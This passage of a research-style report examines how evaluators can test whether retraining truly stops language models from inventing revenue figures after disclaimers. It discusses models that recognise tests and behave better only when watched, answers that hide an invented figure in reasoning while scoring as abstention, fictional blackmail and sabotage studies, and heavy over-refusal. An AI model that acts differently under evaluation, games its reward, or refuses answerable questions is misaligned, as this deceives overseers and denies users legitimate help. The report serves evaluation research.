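Researchers who implant facts in models face a similar problem, because a model can repeat a fact when asked about it and ignore it everywhere else. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines belief depth as how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining. One of the false facts implanted in the study was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The table shows the paper's three criteria for measuring belief depth and how an evaluator might adapt them to the revenue question.

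| Criterion | Test of the cake fact | Possible test of abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Write code for a smart oven, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget | Write a company profile, or work out revenue per employee |
| Robustness | Say that the model's training included something false, or have another model argue against the fact | Object that an earlier version gave a figure, and insist on one |
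| Internal representations | See whether a probe for true statements classifies the fact as true | See whether the hidden states resemble those for other questions the model declines |

Slocum and colleagues compared several ways to implant facts in Llama 3.3 70B. When a persuasive system prompt stated the fact, the model did well on tests of generality but often abandoned the fact under pressure. Models fine-tuned on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, usually passed both kinds of test. By analogy, a system prompt that forbids invented figures might work across many tasks and still fail when a user insists, so evaluators should test without that prompt to find out what the training achieved.

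Even the fine-tuned models were sometimes inconsistent. One that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Similarly, a model could explain that nobody should guess a private company's revenue, and then guess it in a profile.

In a pressure test for guessing, a figure that the model gives only when the user demands a best guess is weak evidence that the old behaviour has survived.

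### What internal signals can add

The result of an internal test depends heavily on the probe. When Slocum and colleagues used a standard truth probe, it classified most of the implanted facts as true, including those that appeared only in the prompt. They then trained stricter probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. These detected most of the false facts and missed only the most plausible ones. But the researchers caution that a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves the facts, because the synthetic documents may leave other traces. For the same reason, a probe that distinguishes a repaired model's abstentions from ordinary ones wouldn't prove that the repair is shallow.

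Shi and colleagues' probes detect a signal that may be present whether or not a model declines unanswerable questions, so finding it doesn't show whether the model's tendency to invent figures is gone.

The probability of the stop token right after the disclaimer is more informative. If the old model gives it 60% after "accounts." and the new model gives it 99%, the new model is much less likely to go on to give a figure. An evaluator with access to the weights can measure this probability even when a cap ends the answer there. This check could still miss figures that don't directly follow the disclaimer, such as one that comes after a sentence recommending the company register.

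### Whether unrelated fine-tuning brings the figures back

An evaluator can also train the repaired model a little more on something unrelated and ask the revenue questions again. *Safety Offset Learning (2026)*, which studies how harmless examples can misalign a model, suggests a practical scale for this training. It fine-tunes models with 3 to 8 billion weights, mostly on 1,000 examples based on Alpaca-Cleaned, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers.

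If the figures return after the extra training, the repair was fragile. A fragile repair differs from a hidden behaviour because the training has changed the model, not just lifted a limit. The training examples may also have taught the model to invent figures afresh, since Becker and colleagues found that ordinary chatbot data can contain many claims a model doesn't know.

To rule this out, the evaluator can give the same 1,000 examples to a comparable model that never invented revenues, such as the parent model. If both models start inventing them, the new examples are the more likely cause. If only the repaired model does, some of the old behaviour probably survived the repair. Shi and colleagues recovered honesty within 60 steps, and this comparison would make their result stronger evidence. If the figures don't return, the repair has withstood a small amount of training, but more training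 or a different kind might still undo it.

### Models that recognise a test

All these tests rely on the model responding to an evaluator as it would to a user. Questions about obscure or nonexistent companies, each paired with a near-identical question that includes the accounts, don't look much like ordinary requests. A model that recognises them as a test might abstain during testing and still invent revenues for users.

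In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tested whether six open-weight models recognise when they are being evaluated. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was supposedly talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. In every model, the probe separated real chats from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But another model, used to check 3,000 responses from each of the six for signs of this awareness, found none in at least 93.9% of them. A lack of remarks like "this looks like a test" is therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't detected one.

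The probe may partly reflect style, since a maths problem reads very differently from a real chat. Heidari and colleagues also didn't measure whether the models became more honest when the signal was stronger. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness (2026)* cites conflicting research on that point. In one study, changing a model's reasoning about being evaluated changed how often it took covert actions. In another, such changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. The paper also cites evidence that knowledge about evaluations can make a model safer without any mention of a test.

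Fine-tuning could complicate the comparison between old and new models. Heidari and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning made the signal in the Olmo 3 family considerably easier to read than it was after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning is a much bigger change than adding a small LoRA. But if retraining also makes a model better at recognising tests, some of its apparent improvement might not carry over to users.

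An evaluator can make the test harder for the model to recognise by starting from real user requests and deleting the information needed to answer them. The evaluator can also repeat the questions with Heidari and colleagues' two openings, one that mentions a real user and one that mentions an evaluator. If the rate of invented figures clearly differs between the two, the behaviour may be hidden rather than removed. Finding no difference would be only mildly reassuring, because the model may recognise the test from the questions themselves.

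### How many clean answers a zero needs

Suppose a model's true rate of invented figures under some format is p. The chance that n independent questions produce none is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If n trials produce no cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 3/n. With no cases in 100 trials, for example, the true rate could still be about 3%.

Many researchers report Wilson intervals instead. The simplest textbook interval uses the observed rate to estimate the margin of error, so with no cases it runs from 0% to 0%, which is absurd. The Wilson interval tries out possible true rates and keeps every p that is close enough to the observed rate p̂:

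|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With no cases, the Wilson interval gives an upper limit of 3.84/(n + 3.84). This is usually a little higher than 3/n, mainly because the interval allows for error in both directions.

| Trials, all clean | 3/n | Upper Wilson limit | Chance of a clean score if the true rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 28% | 74% |
| 40 | 7.5% | 8.8% | 30% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.7% | 5% |
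| 300 | 1% | 1.3% | 0.01% |

In the earlier example, a 40-token cap reduced a model's rate of invented figures from 30% to 3%. An evaluator who asked the capped model 40 questions would have about a 30% chance of finding no invented figures. A perfect score on a few questions is also uncertain. The simple system in Khoeurn and colleagues' study declined 10 out of 10 unanswerable questions, but the Wilson interval for that rate runs from 72% to 100%.

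These calculations require independent trials. Asking 40 questions ten times each doesn't produce 400 independent trials, because a model tends to treat the same question the same way. In Khoeurn and colleagues' study, the simple system received the same correctness score in all three runs on 97 of the 100 questions. They therefore gave a separate interval for each run instead of pooling the runs. Money for more trials is usually better spent on new questions than on repeats.

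When two models answer the same questions, McNemar's test uses the pairing. It ignores every question on which both models invented a figure or neither did, and compares the two remaining groups. If only the old model invented a figure on b questions and only the new model did on c questions, the test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Li and Liu used this test on their 240 summaries. The version tuned on financial writing invented currency amounts in 198 of them, and the version with calculation training did so in 218. The two differed on 46 summaries. In 13 of these only the first version invented amounts, and in 33 only the second did. The statistic is 19²/46, or 7.85, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. When b + c is small, say below 25, an exact version of the test is safer. It calculates how likely a fair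 coin would be to produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

### A worked evaluation

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a developer retrains a model and adds a 40-token output cap in the same release. The developer reports that invented revenues after a disclaimer have fallen from 30% to 0%. An evaluator asks the original and retrained models the same 200 unanswerable questions without a cap, then cuts the saved answers at 40 tokens to see what the cap would have left.

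| | Old model, no cap | New model, no cap | Old model, cap | New model, cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer, then an invented figure | 60 | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| Invented figure without a disclaimer | 20 | 44 | 20 | 44 |
| No invented figure | 120 | 132 | 174 | 156 |
| All invented figures | 80 | 68 | 26 | 44 |

The release notes compare the first column with the last. Without the cap, the new model still invents a revenue figure after a disclaimer in 12% of its answers (Wilson interval 8% to 17%), so the behaviour has not been removed.

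Training reduced the rate of invented figures by 18 percentage points, and the cap alone would have reduced it by 27. These effects can't be added, since together they would take the rate from 30% to −15%. The old model's rate under the cap was already only 3%, so comparing the two models only under the cap would have missed most of the reduction from training.

Matching the answers question by question shows what happened to the 60 cases. On 24 of those questions, the new model abstains. On 20, it gives a figure without a disclaimer, so the behaviour is displaced. On the other 16, it still disclaims and then invents a figure, but the cap hides this.

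The old model alone invents a figure after a disclaimer on 44 questions, and the new model alone on 8. McNemar's test gives a statistic of 23.6, so the reduction in this behaviour is very unlikely to be chance. The reduction in all invented figures, from 80 to 68, is much less certain. The old model alone invents a figure on 30 questions and the new model alone on 18, because the new model also invents figures on some questions where the old one abstained. The statistic here is 2.5, which is below the threshold.

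The evaluator also asks 200 control questions with the accounts included and without a cap. The old model answers 194 correctly and the new model 188, so general refusal doesn't explain the results.

The cap hides 24 invented revenues, and retraining has moved many others into answers without a disclaimer. Users now see 44 invented revenues, down from 80 before the release, but none of the 44 comes with a disclaimer. If the old model had been given the cap without retraining, users would have seen only 26.

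## Training meant to stop the behaviour, and how far it has been tested

In that example, retraining stopped some of the inventions, but in other cases it removed only the disclaimer and left the invented figure. Real training could have the same mixed effect, and it wouldn't show in most published scores. No published method appears to be designed specifically to stop invented figures after a disclaimer. The nearest ones train models to admit ignorance, leave out doubtful claims or avoid wrong answers.

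### Learning "I don't know" from a model's own mistakes

Early methods started from questions that a model got wrong. *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models* (Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel, 2026) describes R-Tuning, a 2024 method, as training a model on such questions with "I don't know" as the label. Training of this kind is loosely called IDK-tuning (for "I don't know"), and includes the project in Wen and colleagues' survey that replaced a model's wrong or uncertain answers before fine-tuning.

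For the revenue question, a training example would consist of the question and the answer "I don't know", with no figure after it. The usual side effect of such training is over-refusal, which means declining questions the model could have answered. Shi and colleagues found over-refusal on FalseQA both after retraining on "I don't know" examples and after their neuron-restoring repair.

Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel object that these methods tie abstention to particular facts. A model may learn which questions to decline without learning to detect when it lacks an answer. The labels also fit only one model, because a question that a small model can't answer may be easy for a large one.

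### Questions about things that don't exist

Their alternative is to ask about terms that don't exist, which no model should know. They started with 909 invented terms and kept the 676 that passed checks against three search engines and Dolma, a large public collection of training text. Each question about an invented term also contains a real one. One such question is how bad publicity affects a company's reputation "in the midst of an information cascade flux". The example answer discusses publicity, then ends with a statement that the model has no information about information cascade flux.

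Three large models wrote the answers, using a prompt that identified the unknown terms. The resulting dataset, HypoTermInstruct, has 31,487 responses to 11,151 questions. Some of the questions contain only real terms.

The researchers ran 400 pairs of LoRA fine-tunings on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, using both the pretrained-only and the instruction-tuned version of each. Both runs in a pair had the same settings and the same number of examples (68,856). One run used only ordinary instruction data, and the other replaced 13% of that data with 8,961 HypoTermInstruct examples. The models were trained only to match the example answers. The table shows the median change, in points, from including the HypoTermInstruct examples.

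| | Invented-term test | Supported claims in biographies | General knowledge | Safety | Direct refusals on real terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, pretrained only | +0.19 | +0.39 | −0.26 | −1.87 | +0.10 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | +1.15 | +0.86 | −0.26 | −0.58 | +0.19 |
| Gemma, pretrained only | +24.95 | +0.69 | −0.35 | −2.29 | +1.84 |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | +25.91 | +0.61 | −0.31 | −0.46 | +1.41 |

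Gemma improved greatly on the invented-term test, even though the test's topics and terms were absent from its training data. Llama barely changed. Over-refusal was small, and a drop in answers that ignored the real terms altogether outweighed it. The drop in safety was statistically significant only for models that had been pretrained but not trained further. The researchers suggest that the examples taught these models to be as helpful as possible unless they were uncertain, even on harmful requests.

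Every gain was below one point on the biographies, which are a different kind of task from the training questions. One biography shows what a developer would hope for. Asked about the singer Liam Payne, both models in a pair wrongly called him an actor. The control model then invented film roles, and its 49 claims scored about 10% for accuracy. The other model stopped after 12 claims and scored 83%. But the researchers chose this example from the pair with the largest difference in scores. The median length of biographies hardly changed, so such early stops can't have been common.

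The way the researchers scored the invented-term test is a larger problem for the revenue question. An answer passes if it mentions both terms, acknowledges that the invented one is unknown and doesn't deny the real one. "I have no information about information cascade flux, but it cost companies $40 million in 2019" would meet all three criteria. The automatic judge agreed with human labels on 97.2% of 400 answers, but the criteria don't cover what a model says after admitting that it doesn't know the invented term.

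The example answers give some reason for optimism because they end soon after the admission, which teaches a model to stop there. But in the revenue answer the disclaimer comes first, and the study doesn't show whether a trained model would stop there too. Gemma's answers on this test became 42% to 49% longer, so shorter answers can't explain the main result. This rules out one kind of hiding, but the test can't distinguish a model that abstains from one that disclaims and then invents a figure.

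### Cutting doubtful claims or listing them afterwards

Becker and colleagues found that refusals in the training data did little good when the other answers contained claims the model didn't know. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, change those other answers. Their method, UNIT, first estimates how familiar the model is with each claim in a human-written answer. For every token x in the claim, it takes the alternatives the model considers most likely, and a second model sorts them by whether they keep the claim's meaning or contradict it. The token's score is

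s(x) = P(keeps the meaning) / [P(keeps the meaning) + P(contradicts it)]

and the claim's uncertainty is

1 − s(x₁) × s(x₂) × … × s(xₙ)

Suppose a training answer gives the company's revenue as $4.2 million. If the model puts 10% of the relevant probability on that figure and 90% on other figures, the figure's score is 0.1. If every other token scores 1, the claim's uncertainty is 0.9.

UNIT treats the most uncertain quarter of all claims as unfamiliar, a cutoff Wu and colleagues chose for simplicity. A dataset would therefore lose a quarter of its claims whether it contained famous facts or obscure revenue figures.

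One version, UNIT-cut, has a language model rewrite each answer without the unfamiliar claims. If no claims remain, the answer becomes an apology with no information, so the revenue example would become an abstention. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on eight data mixtures, with and without the cuts. They checked the models' claims in biographies and in descriptions of things without a Wikipedia page.

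The share of supported claims rose in all 32 comparisons, by 1 to 21 points. Shorter answers might explain part of this, since GPT-4o's biographies in Zhao and colleagues' study were 4 points more accurate at 100 words than at about 500. A gain of 20 points would be hard to get just by shortening answers.

A judge compared the models' answers with a baseline model's for informativeness, ignoring whether they were true. It rated Llama's answers less informative in all 16 comparisons and Qwen's more informative in 11 of 16. The stronger model may have had less useful knowledge to lose.

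The share of supported claims is a better measure for this purpose than a count of admissions, because a false figure lowers the share whether or not a disclaimer comes first. The answers were also long enough for inventions to appear. But the score combines all kinds of claims, so it can't show how often a figure followed a disclaimer. It also counts a lucky guess as supported.

The other version, UNIT-ref, keeps the original answer and adds a list of its doubtful claims at the end. If there are more than ten such claims, a general statement of low confidence replaces the list. A training example for the revenue question would read, "Its 2019 revenue was about $4.2 million. I am not sure about: Its 2019 revenue was about $4.2 million."

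The training is designed to make the original answer more probable along with the warning, so the figure stays. Even if the training worked perfectly, the model would still invent revenues and only warn the reader afterwards. When Wu and colleagues removed the lists and assessed only the answers, they found no significant change in truthfulness or informativeness.

The value of UNIT-ref therefore depends on how well the list picks out false claims. The researchers measured this with balanced accuracy:

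½ × (share of false claims listed + share of true claims not listed)

The trained models identified false claims with a balanced accuracy of 50.5% to 55.4%, where listing claims at random would score 50%. A score of 55% could mean, for example, that the list included 30% of the false claims and 20% of the true ones, which would be little help to a reader deciding what to check. The models had learned to predict their own uncertainty scores considerably better, with balanced accuracies of 57% to 72%. But uncertainty is only a rough guide to falsehood, and even with the best possible cutoff, the uncertainty scores themselves would have reached only 57% to 66% at identifying false claims.

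Keeping doubtful figures can be acceptable in a long draft that someone will check claim by claim, because a wrong but plausible detail may be easier to correct than a missing one. The reader must receive the list of doubtful claims, and it must be accurate enough to guide the checking. UNIT-ref is poorly suited to software that copies the revenue into a database, or to answers with a strict length limit, because the figure could appear without its warning. It also makes little sense for a question that asks for a single number, because if the model doubts that number, nothing else in the answer is worth keeping.

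### Penalising wrong answers

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, changed the reward in reinforcement learning rather than the example answers. They first confirmed that instructions weren't enough. When told they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, 11 leading models of the time still typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

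The Reinforced Hesitation method gives the model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. The method applies Kalai and colleagues' penalty rule during training. Answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the model's chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% when λ is 1 and about 91% when λ is 10.

The researchers trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on difficult mathematics problems, using a different penalty for each copy. They tested the copies on 2,538 problems, with 16 answers to each problem. The last two columns of the table show the average score each copy would get under a penalty of 1 and a penalty of 10.

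| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and reduced correct answers by only one point. A penalty of 10 reduced errors by about 9 points and correct answers by about 26, so roughly three quarters of the extra abstentions replaced answers that would have been right. That may be worthwhile where errors have serious consequences, but in most products it would count as heavy over-refusal.

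The penalty can also make a model stop answering altogether. In a separate experiment on logic puzzles with Qwen3-1.7B, a model trained with a penalty of 20 declined everything. With a penalty of 10, the model declined 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 of training, but only about 10% by step 300. A developer who stopped training at step 80 and checked only the error rate would have rated the model excellent, although it was almost useless.

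All these problems have correct answers, so the models learned to decline the ones they found difficult. The revenue question can't be answered without the accounts, however easy it looks. In principle the same reward would work there, since any figure would lose points and "I don't know" would not. The same trade-off appeared on medical questions, including a dataset the models hadn't trained on, but those questions also have correct answers.

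The reward for correctness depends only on the final answer, which the model writes in a marked slot. If the model disclaims knowledge in its reasoning and then puts $4.2 million in the slot, it correctly loses λ points. But it could write "revenue was probably about $4.2 million" in the reasoning and "I don't know" in the slot without penalty. A score based on the slot would count that as an abstention. An evaluator would have to read the whole response and then ask the question without a slot to find out whether training had removed the figure or just moved it.

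Mohamadi and colleagues also use "I don't know" as a signal to ask again, which creates another problem with unanswerable questions. On the logic puzzles, allowing up to 64 attempts raised the correct answers of the model trained with a penalty of 1 from 77.5% to 92.5%. Its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and the remaining answers, which include the wrong ones, rose from 3% to 7%.

For solvable puzzles, that may be a good trade. But if the model is asked the revenue question again, any figure it gives will be invented. If a model has a 5% chance of giving a figure on each attempt, the chance of at least one figure in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. A product that automatically retries after an abstention could undo most of the benefit of the training.

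### Whether the training carries over to other formats

The main experiments on all three methods used prose or a fixed answer slot, so they don't show whether a model that learns to abstain in those formats would also leave a revenue field empty in a JSON form. Research on quite different behaviour gives some reason to doubt that it would.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Claude models from blackmailing people or sabotaging research in fictional scenarios. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like the test, each with a response that avoided the misconduct. The misconduct rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example responses also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

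Training on scenarios like the test didn't reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, even though the test result looks like removal. The researchers warn that such training makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Another dataset, about 1/28 the size, contained only chats in which Claude advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma. It worked just as well on the original test, and the resulting model did better on the audits.

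Blackmail is an action the model chooses in a story with an obvious moral conflict, whereas an invented revenue figure may just be the most probable way to complete a sentence. So the results don't show that training on revenue questions would fail elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues themselves consider direct training sensible for some narrow problems, such as a particular way of getting around a model's safeguards.

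Invention doesn't look that narrow, however, because GPT-5.5's results in Usman's tests depended heavily on the answer format. A developer who trained a model only on short revenue questions and tested it on similar ones could easily get a misleading result of zero invented figures.

In work closer to the problem of invented figures, the same researchers taught models new facts about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, through either ordinary documents or chats containing the same information. The models that learned from documents did better on tests of recall and hallucination. The researchers suggest that answering questions about unfamiliar facts in chats may teach a model to fabricate answers on that topic. This explanation is still a hypothesis, but it fits Kang and colleagues' finding about unfamiliar examples. A team adding company information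 to a model may therefore want to consider using documents instead of question-and-answer pairs.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training at Anthropic often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a researcher's account of a team's experience, and it concerns character more than factual answers. It is a good reason to test new formats, but weak evidence of whether those tests would find invented figures.

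*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results. AI agents designed training methods for ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery of users. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with several turns of conversation, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents had optimised each method against several benchmarks at once, which may have made it harder to succeed by fitting the quirks of one test.

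Varying the training prompts can also help. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools and more varied system prompts to chat-based training, without changing the users' requests. Misconduct in the fictional scenarios fell faster, even though the tools were useless for the tasks.

A comparable experiment for invented figures would train a model to abstain from answering the revenue question when it doesn't have the company's accounts. The training examples would cover prose, a company profile and a JSON field that accepts null, and matching examples would supply the accounts. The researcher would leave one format, such as an email to an investor, out of training. If the model then omitted the revenue from the email when it lacked the accounts, and included it when it had them, the training would have carried over to at least one new format.
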